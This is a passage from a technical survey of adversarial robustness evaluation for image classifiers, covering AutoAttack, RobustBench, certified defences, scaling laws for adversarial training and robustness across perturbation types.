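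The designers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Another common fault was that the attack maximised a loss that did not measure whether it had succeeded. Suppose the true class is "cat", and one permitted change to the image gives cat, dog and deer the probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.92, and the network still classifies the image as a cat. Another permitted change gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The loss is only −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.80, but the network now classifies the image as a dog. An attack that maximised the loss perfectly would select the first change, so the network would wrongly be counted as robust on this image.

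Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training is too weak to find adversarial examples reliably, the network doesn't learn to resist stronger attacks. Thermometer encoding had shown the same pattern. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to reach 80% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone.

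Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. But few researchers have the time or motive to spend weeks breaking their own defence, and readers can't easily tell whether they tried hard enough.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone can run without tuning. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

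- Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss removes the need to choose a step size, which can decide whether PGD succeeds. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled.
- Auto-PGD with the "difference of logits ratio" (DLR) loss deals with networks whose ordinary loss has a vanishing gradient. It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
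- FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It uses the gradients of the class scores and can work on some networks where the gradient of the loss is useless.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the network's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

The DLR loss corrects a fault that is easy to produce by accident. Suppose a network gives cat, dog and deer the scores 4, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the network's answers or which image changes fool it. But the probability of "dog" falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the ordinary loss then becomes exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to move in.

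The DLR loss divides one difference of scores by another:

DLR = −(z_y − max of the other scores) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the true class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, this loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 does not change it. It is also positive only when the network's answer is wrong, which avoids the fault in the ordinary loss described above.

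Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, excluding those that make random choices. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The table shows five CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255: two with adversarial training, and the defences by Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Xiao et al.

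| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, ordinary loss | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% | 56.4% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
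| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The adversarially trained networks lose about three points, and the three white-box attacks give nearly the same results on them. On the other networks, a tester who relied on one attack could have badly misjudged robustness. Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss hardly lowered the accuracy of the network of Pang and colleagues, which has no robustness. FAB failed on every picture for the network of Xiao and colleagues. That network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the picture make its scores jump.

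More recent work suggests that AutoAttack is close to the best available test under ℓ∞ and somewhat further from it under ℓ2. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of gradient attacks and tested it on 13 defences they had not used to design it. At the usual ℓ2 budgets, their attacks reduced robust accuracy to an average of 1.5 percentage points below AutoAttack's result, and in one case to 15.5% compared with AutoAttack's 20.3%. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was the stronger attack by 0.2 points.

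AutoAttack takes a lot of computation, because each attack runs on the pictures that the previous ones failed to fool the network with, and a robust network leaves many of these. Scionis and colleagues counted up to about 6,700 passes through the network per picture under ℓ∞. Some researchers therefore use a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, uses 40 steps instead of 100, and tests on a quarter of the pictures. Comparisons within that paper are still fair, since every network faces the same attack, but its figures may be too high to compare with those from the full test.

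### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its rankings and excludes defences on which the test would be unreliable. Croce and colleagues require a network to have gradients that are not zero in general, to give the same output every time for the same picture, and to classify without running an optimisation loop. These rules exclude most of the tricks that Athalye and colleagues had exposed. They may also exclude a defence that works, which Croce and colleagues accept in order to get figures that people can trust.

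A new leaderboard entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves, so the ranking does not depend on the designers' own tests. If anyone later finds an attack that reduces the network's accuracy further, the leaderboard also shows that lower accuracy.

AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. A black-box attack that succeeds where white-box attacks fail is the second warning sign above, and it means the network needs an adaptive attack. The network of Xiao and colleagues prompted this rule. Its accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when Square Attack ran from 30 random starts instead of one. Defences that break the entry rules need adaptive attacks even without this warning, because no standard test works reliably on them.

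### Attack strength and sample size

The choice of attack affects measured robustness even for an ordinary adversarially trained network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of ResNet-101, a 101-layer convolutional network, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The network classified 71.0% correctly without an attack, 46.5% under PGD with 100 steps, and 42.2% under AutoAttack, with both attacks at 4/255.

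The gap between PGD and AutoAttack results varies between networks, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every PGD figure would not correct for it. For ConvNeXt-L, a newer and larger convolutional network, PGD gave 61.7% and AutoAttack 60.1%. ConvNeXt-L led ResNet-101 by 15.2 points under PGD and 17.9 under AutoAttack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses that PGD results also depend on how the tester sets up the attack.

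There is a separate error from testing on a sample of pictures. With a measured accuracy p on N randomly chosen pictures, the 95% margin is about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / N ).

For p = 0.422 and N = 1,000, the margin is 0.031, so another sample could easily have given 39% or 45%. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, the margin for the same accuracy would be about one point. Samples of around 1,000 remain common because the attacks take so much computation. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs AutoAttack on 1,024 pictures. A one-point lead in such a test is very weak evidence that one network is more robust, unless both were tested on the same pictures and their results differed on few of them.

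Sampling error can make a network look more or less robust than it is, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A weak attack always makes the network look more robust than it is, and testing more pictures does not correct this. PGD and AutoAttack were run on the same 1,000 pictures, and AutoAttack fooled ResNet-101 on 43 more of them, so the 4.3-point gap between the two results comes from the attacks and not from sampling.

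### Robustness curves

Robust accuracy at a single budget ε is one point on a curve. To draw the whole curve, the tester finds the size of the smallest change to each image that makes the classifier wrong, then plots the share of images for which this size exceeds ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy when ε = 0 and falls towards zero as ε grows.

Two such curves can cross. Suppose the smallest harmful changes for five pictures have ℓ2 lengths of 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 on network A, and 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2 on network B. At the usual budget of 0.5, A has 80% robust accuracy and B has 40%. At 0.8, A has 0% and B still has 40%.

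Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of defences can change with the attack budget. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ changes scored 70.3% and one trained against three norms at once scored 58.9%, but the second scored higher at larger budgets. They also ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at a range of ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them changed rank by at least five places. All ten of their ImageNet networks changed rank by at least two places under ℓ∞.

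These counts probably exaggerate the problem. Each curve is based on 1,000 images, so networks a point or two apart may swap places by chance, and at very small budgets the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of networks that changed order at budgets above the usual one.

One proposal is to rank defences by the area under the curve, which avoids choosing a budget. By this measure, the network trained against three norms scores slightly higher than its rival. But the area includes budgets so large that a permitted change might alter what the picture shows, and an engineer who cares only about small changes would still prefer the rival. Publishing the whole curve lets readers compare the defences at the budgets that matter to them.

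The measured curve is also an upper bound, because further attacks can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues use this to save time. If a new defence already falls below an old one after a quick test, they reject the new one without running the full test. This settles the ranking under the full test, although a future attack could still lower the older defence's curve below the newer one's.

### Certificates

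A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the network's prediction for a given image. The share of images that are classified correctly and have a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and it holds even against attacks not yet invented. Croce and Hein report a certified robust accuracy of 93.32% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for one MNIST network trained with certification in mind. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, which is an upper bound, so the true robust accuracy lies in the narrow range between the two figures.

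For large networks, the usual method is randomized smoothing. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an ℓ2 length below

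R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the smoothed answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2.

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The worst case is a flat boundary between the classes, since with any other boundary and the same p_A, an attacker needs at least as large a change to the picture. If the boundary is flat and 97.7% of the noisy copies fall on the "cat" side, the boundary is two standard deviations away, and an attacker has to move the picture that far before "cat" loses its majority.

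With σ = 0.25, a picture therefore needs p_A of about 97.7% to get a certificate at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Noise of that size typically changes a pixel value by about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, and the network must still recognise the picture. More noise would allow a larger radius but make the pictures harder to recognise.

Randomized smoothing gives much weaker guarantees under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. Guaranteeing robustness to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, because an attacker may change all 3,072 values by that much. At σ = 0.25, that radius is nearly seven standard deviations of the noise. The tester can only estimate p_A by sampling, and even if 100,000 noisy copies of a single image all gave the same answer, the estimate would support a radius of only about 3.8 standard deviations at 99.9% confidence.

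In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 against large perturbations. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), not much has changed, as randomized smoothing requires substantial computation and the radii it certifies are typically smaller than changes people cannot see. Adversarial training still holds up in practice, but for most networks that use it, the evidence of robustness is that many attacks have failed, rather than a proof.

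## How much robustness to attack has adversarial training achieved?

The best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 73.71% of the test pictures correctly under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 reaches 44.04%. A network with standard training classifies 94.78% of the unaltered pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. Adversarial training has therefore greatly improved robustness, but an attacker who can inspect the best network still succeeds on more than a quarter of the pictures.

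### The record

The table gives the best CIFAR-10 entry as of the end of each year in which the record changed. The robust accuracies are the lowest that any known attack had produced by April 2026, so some are below what the designers first claimed. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is the layer count and the second is how many times wider the layers are than in the basic design.

| Year | Network | Extra training pictures | Clean | Robust |
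|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row is the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. *VanillaBench*, which ranks by AutoAttack alone, gives first place to a version of this network with an added operation called MeanSparse, at 75.28%. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the values inside the network. When attackers approximated the gradient of that operation, as Athalye and colleagues had done with thermometer encoding, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. MeanSparse had also seemed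 to improve the 2023 network, from 71.07% to 72.08%, until the same kind of attack reduced its accuracy to 68.94%.

No entry on the leaderboard dates from after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues first in June 2026. The leaderboard lists only networks that researchers submit, so a better one may exist elsewhere. Most entries are far below the record. The average robust accuracy in *VanillaBench* is 53.44% for 98 CIFAR-10 networks and 32.12% for 38 networks on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

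Progress on ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, looks similar.

| Date | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | best checkpoint of Rice and colleagues | 37.3% (PGD only) |
| before June 2024 | best leaderboard entry | 59.56% |
| latest | Swin-L, a transformer, with MeanSparse | 62.12% (AutoAttack only) |

The 2020 figure would be lower under AutoAttack. The latest comes from *VanillaBench* and deserves some suspicion after what happened to MeanSparse on CIFAR-10. Outside the leaderboard, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claims a much higher ℓ∞ robust accuracy for a very large transformer trained on about a billion web images. The claimed accuracy is 11.4 points above the previous record, which would put it at about 71%.

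### What drove the gains

About half of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came without a larger network or more images. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reached 58.04% with the same WideResNet-34-10 design as Mądry and colleagues and no extra data. That is 14 points more than they got, and the gain must come from better training methods. The remaining 16 points to the present record came with bigger networks, more data and further changes in method.

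Several papers on the leaderboard trained more than one network, which helps separate these causes. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million synthetic pictures for every network and reached a robust accuracy of 58.50% with an 18-layer network, 63.38% with WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% with WideResNet-70-16. Increasing the size eventually helps less, though. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), with one million synthetic pictures, going from 70 layers to 106 added only 0.4 points.

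Extra training images matter at least as much as network size. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports 57.14% accuracy under attack for WideResNet-70-16 without extra images and 65.87% with them. The much smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76% with extra images, beating the larger network trained without them. Without extra images, WideResNet-70-16 was only 0.3 points ahead of WideResNet-34-20. A large network seems to need a lot of data before its size improves robustness much.

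Better image generators then made synthetic pictures more useful. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used 20 million pictures from a newer generator to train a WideResNet-28-10 to 67.31% robust accuracy, nearly four points more than the 2021 paper got from the same design with 100 million. Other parts of the training may have differed, so the newer generator may not explain the whole gain.

The evidence for pretraining on CIFAR-10 is weaker. Pretraining means training a network on another dataset or task before adjusting it, or fine-tuning it, for the target one. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reached 54.92%, well above Mądry and colleagues but less than two points above what TRADES achieved that year without extra data. The protection can also largely disappear after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein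 and Giryes (2025) list three adversarially pretrained networks that were fine-tuned this way, with accuracies of 6%, 18% and 3% under 20 steps of PGD.

Yagoda and colleagues tried to do without adversarial training. They took an image generator that had learned to remove noise from pictures, froze its weights, and trained a small classifier on its internal values. Their best CIFAR-10 version had a clean accuracy of 73% and, they report, 56% under AutoAttack. The 56% is doubtful because the same network scored 44.38% under Auto-PGD, which is part of AutoAttack, so the full test should not give a higher figure. The method also adds random noise to every picture before classifying it, which makes the standard test unreliable. Versions with a simpler final layer fell to 4% or 5% under attack. Yagoda and colleagues present the method as an option that needs little compute but does not match adversarial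 training.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

The best CIFAR-10 entries are all convolutional. The highest transformer entry reaches 57.58%, but it dates from 2022. On ImageNet, convolutional networks and transformers are close, based on figures from Reznik and colleagues for four networks on the same 1,000 pictures.

| Network | Design | Weights | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
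| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The top two rows are not evidence that transformers are more robust, because ViT-B has about twice as many weights as ResNet-101 and the two were trained differently. All four networks were trained against three-step PGD at 4/255, but ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule with plain gradient descent. The others trained for 300 epochs with AdamW, a newer optimisation method, and stronger random alterations of the training images.

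ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are a fairer comparison, since they are almost the same size and were trained with similar recipes. Swin-L is ahead by 2.2 points, or 22 images out of 1,000, which is weak evidence that either design is better. The gap between the two convolutional networks is much larger, so whether a network is convolutional or a transformer probably matters less than other differences.

### A scaling law for robustness

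Bartoldson and colleagues set out to measure how much more robustness could be gained from even larger networks and more data. They trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 and 316 million weights, on synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures from seven sources that differed in quality. Four of the sources supplied training sets of 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million pictures, and the other three supplied sets of up to 30 million. This gave 233 combinations of network and training set.

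They measured picture quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of synthetic and real pictures after a standard network has processed them. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match exactly. Their sources had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65.

For each network they computed the TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test pictures under a 40-step PGD attack. They then fitted a formula with three terms. With N for the number of weights, D for the number of training pictures and F for the FID, it is

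L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower. Low-quality images raise this floor and also make the second term smaller, so adding more of them helps less.

To turn a loss into an accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results: accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

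Their record network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million pictures (counting repeats), and the best source had an FID of 1.65. The three terms come to about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, for a total loss of 0.70 and a predicted accuracy of about 74%. Four fifths of that loss is the floor of 0.56, which would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited pictures of this quality. At that floor, the predicted accuracy is about 84%. With perfect pictures (F = 0), the floor drops to 0.48 and the predicted accuracy rises to 90%, which is the ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues report.

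Because the exponents are small, the approach to the ceiling is very slow. Halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many pictures. Since computation grows with N times D, halving both takes about 370 times as much computation. By the formula, a run with ten times the computation of the record run and pictures of the same quality would add only about 2.4 points.

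Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with perfect training images. The record run used a little over 10²¹. They estimate that 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do 10³⁰ operations. Under the formula, a network with a few trillion weights would train on tens of trillions of images to learn to sort 32 × 32 images into ten classes.

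The study also suggested that the 2023 network of Wang and colleagues, with 267 million weights, was too large for the number of pictures it was trained on. When synthetic pictures are good, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a network with 79 million weights on over three times as many pictures, using the same total computation. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network, and needs less than a third of the computation to run.

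### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels

An attack budget of 8/255 is supposed to leave the content of a picture unchanged, so a ceiling below 100% seems odd at first. Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether the content does stay the same. AutoAttack had fooled their record-setting network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research group labelled the attacked versions of these pictures and rated their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

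The people did 25% worse on the attacked versions than on the originals, and each did at least 21% worse. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The remaining 9.54% average human error is the source of the often-quoted figure that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their labels.

A direct count of invalid pictures gives a lower number. Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four human judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had made the picture look like a member of the wrong class. The rest were too unclear to label.

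A robust accuracy of 100% is therefore the wrong target for the benchmark. If a permitted change turns a picture of a horse into a picture of a dog, a classifier with perfect human judgement will answer "dog" and be marked wrong. Without the 727 pictures, the record network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for people is 96.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing such pictures from the test and designing attacks that must keep each picture's label correct.

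The argument that some attacked pictures are invalid is convincing, but the exact percentage is uncertain. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and they knew the dataset. Some of their errors also had nothing to do with the attack. If "25% worse" means percentage points, the average person mislabelled about 950 of the attacked pictures and would have mislabelled about 300 of them without the attack.

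Other considerations suggest that the human ceiling is below 90%. The attack was designed to fool the network, and nobody searched for the changes that would most confuse a person. Such a search might well find changes that make people misclassify some of the 7,371 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues assumed they would get right. As Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, the 90% therefore does not measure human robust accuracy in the sense used for networks.

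The list of 727 pictures can't simply be used to correct every network's score either. It contains only pictures on which the record network failed, so removing them was bound to raise that network's score. An attack on another network would change the pictures differently and might produce a different list.

### How far the forecast can be trusted

The formula works well when extrapolated a short way beyond the data used to fit it. It accurately predicted the losses of networks trained on pictures from two sources not used in the fit. Its prediction of about 74% for the record network was also good, even though that run used five times as many pictures as any run in the fit. AutoAttack gave 73.71%, but the formula predicts accuracy under PGD, which is usually about one point higher, so the prediction was slightly too low, if anything.

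The 90% ceiling is much less certain, because the runs never came near it. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three kinds of curve and describe the conclusions as similar. All three imply that the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its training, but their predictions of loss differ. For 10²⁵ operations on one set of pictures, the simplest curve, a power law with no floor, predicts a loss of 0.50, while the other two predict 0.61 and 0.63. On the accuracy line, these losses correspond to 88%, 80% and 79%. The loss of 0.50 is below the floor of 0.56 that the formula above gives for those pictures, so the existence of a floor is partly an assumption about the shape of the curve.

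Its height is uncertain too. The third curve gives a minimum loss of 0.52 for perfect pictures, which corresponds to 87% accuracy. No generator in the study had an FID below 1.65, and extrapolating from there to zero contributes six percentage points of the 90%. The conversion from loss to accuracy is also an extrapolation, because it uses a straight line fitted to networks with accuracies up to about 70%, and the relationship may curve above that. Bartoldson and colleagues see the formula and the human study as supporting each other because both give 90%. Both estimates are imprecise, so some of that agreement is probably luck.

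The formula also holds the training method fixed, with WideResNets, the TRADES loss and ten-step PGD. Better methods once added 14 points with the same network design and data, and a new one could change the formula's constants or exponents. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is best read as the compute needed to reach human level by scaling the 2024 method. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude much the same and call for more efficient algorithms and better architectures. They also caution that their results cover only one family of networks on CIFAR-10.

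Later results have hardly tested this. The CIFAR-10 record has not moved since 2024, which fits a forecast of slow gains, but the record would also have stood if nobody had paid for a larger run. A run with ten times the record's computation would be a fair test. The formula predicts about 76% accuracy under PGD for such a run, and a result well above that would be evidence against the floor.

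## Does the protection hold against attacks of other kinds?

A network that resists the attack used in training may have hardly any protection against a different one. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. It classified 71.0% of the test pictures correctly under that attack, but only about 9% when the attacker could rotate and shift them a little. A network with standard training got 5.9% against the same rotations and shifts. Adversarial training does make some other attacks less effective, even though they weren't used in training.

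### What one budget guarantees about another

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, each allow changes that the other forbids. A network that resists every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 is guaranteed to resist ℓ2 changes only up to a length of 8/255, or 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget. A longer change could exceed the ℓ∞ limit by altering a single value. A network that resists every ℓ2 change of length up to 0.5 is guaranteed to resist ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, or 2.3/255.

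Protection in one norm can even reduce protection in another. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker with an ℓ1 budget can change a few values a lot or many values very slightly. The table compares how far an attacker can move the scores of two linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 pictures. The "spread" classifier, from the earlier example of cats and dogs, has 3,072 weights of ±0.01. The "concentrated" classifier has a single weight of 0.554 and ignores the other values. The two lists of weights have the same Euclidean length.

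| Budget | Spread | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.017 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| ℓ1, 2000/255 ≈ 7.8 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

The last figure is 0.55 because a value can move by at most 1, from black to white. If each classifier gave a cat picture a score of 0.5, the ℓ∞ attacker could fool only the spread classifier, and the ℓ1 attacker could fool only the concentrated one.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can resist both kinds of attack. Their artificial inputs have one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which usually matches the class. They also have many weak features, each of which follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +η for one class and −η for the other. With 3,072 weak features and η = 0.036, any one of them is nearly useless for identifying the class, but their sum identifies it 97.7% of the time.

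An ℓ∞ attacker who may move every feature by 2η, or 0.072, can make the weak features look like those of the other class but hardly affects the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but hardly affects the weak ones. If the ℓ∞ attacker alters a cat, the strong feature still indicates "cat" but the weak features now indicate "dog". The ℓ1 attacker produces the same combination by altering a dog. The two altered inputs have identical distributions, so any answer the classifier gives is right for one and wrong for the other. Its accuracy across the two attacks therefore averages at most 50%, no better than random guessing.

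Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for rotations and shifts. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores those positions has to rely on the weak features, which the ℓ∞ attacker controls. They concede that real pictures are much more complicated than these data, so the theorems show that such a conflict can exist but don't establish how severe it is for photographs.

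### Transfer between norms

On CIFAR-10 the conflict was fairly mild. Tramèr and Boneh trained WideResNets against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, ℓ1 changes of 2000/255, or both, and tested them on 1,000 pictures. For the network in the last row, they ran both attacks on every training picture and trained on whichever gave the higher loss. In the last column, the attacker may use either attack on each picture.

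| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Robustness transferred much better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ than from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. Training against ℓ1 attacks gave three quarters of the ℓ∞ robustness that ℓ∞ training gave, while training against ℓ∞ attacks gave only a quarter of the ℓ1 robustness that ℓ1 training gave. Training against both lowered robustness by 5.3 points against ℓ∞ and 3.7 points against ℓ1, compared with networks trained against only that type of attack.

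Gradient masking can make a network look more robust to other kinds of attack than it is. On MNIST, a network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 scored 78.1% under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 2. An attack that does not use gradients reduced this to 14.0%. The network's first layer had learned to ignore almost everything below a brightness of 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an ℓ∞ attacker can't raise them past that threshold. An ℓ2 attacker can raise a few of them past it, but the gradient at a black pixel doesn't show that this would help. Training on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together produced the same masking, and the best such network withstood all three on only 52.4% of the images.

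### Rotations and shifts

In 2017, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues showed that an attacker can fool a classifier just by rotating and shifting pictures, and that ℓ∞ training sometimes makes this easier. Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels, and tried many combinations on each picture. This search uses no gradients, so gradient masking is not a concern.

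Judging from the reported averages, a network trained on rotations and shifts classified about 83% of the pictures correctly under that kind of attack. Its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack was 0.0%, the same as with standard training. A network trained on both kinds of attack scored 65.7% against an attacker who could choose either. It could have scored 71% if the two kinds of training had not interfered with each other.

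This network was weaker when the attacker combined ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh split the budget between them, so that an attacker might use half of each allowance, rotating a picture by up to 15 degrees, shifting it by up to 1.5 pixels and changing each pixel value by up to 2/255. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes in the same way lowered accuracy by only about three points. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) describes a version of TRADES that includes combinations in training. For each picture, it picks at random an ℓ∞ attack, a rotation and shift, or a combination of the two.

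### Larger budgets and unforeseen attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran the broadest of the early studies, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 networks against eight attacks at a range of budgets. Most of their results are for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their accuracies are not comparable with AutoAttack results because their attacks aim for a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing an error of any kind.

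Protection falls quickly as the attack budget grows. The best accuracy from any ℓ∞ training was 66.9% at 8/255, 40.1% at 16/255 and 12.9% at 32/255. Adversarial training penalises errors only within its own budget, so the objective allows the class boundary to lie just outside it. Training with a larger budget moves the boundary further away, but when Kang and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255, clean accuracy fell from 79.8% to 70.8%.

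For attacks that a network had not met in training, they used ℓ1 changes and five others:

- Elastic warps the picture smoothly, as if someone had printed it on rubber.
- JPEG alters the numbers that store the picture in compressed form.
- Fog covers the picture with simulated fog and adjusts its pattern to cause errors.
- Snow does the same with the brightness and direction of snowflakes.
- Gabor overlays a pattern of wavy stripes.

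These attacks search for weather effects that make the classifier fail, whereas the usual tests of corruption robustness choose the effects at random. The snowflakes became fainter during the search but still caused more errors than heavy random snow.

Kang and colleagues give each network a score for each attack. The score is the network's average accuracy over six attack sizes, as a percentage of the average of the best accuracies from training on that same attack. For ℓ∞, those best accuracies average about 60%, so a score of 83 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 50%. The table's last column averages the scores for the six unforeseen attacks.

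| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
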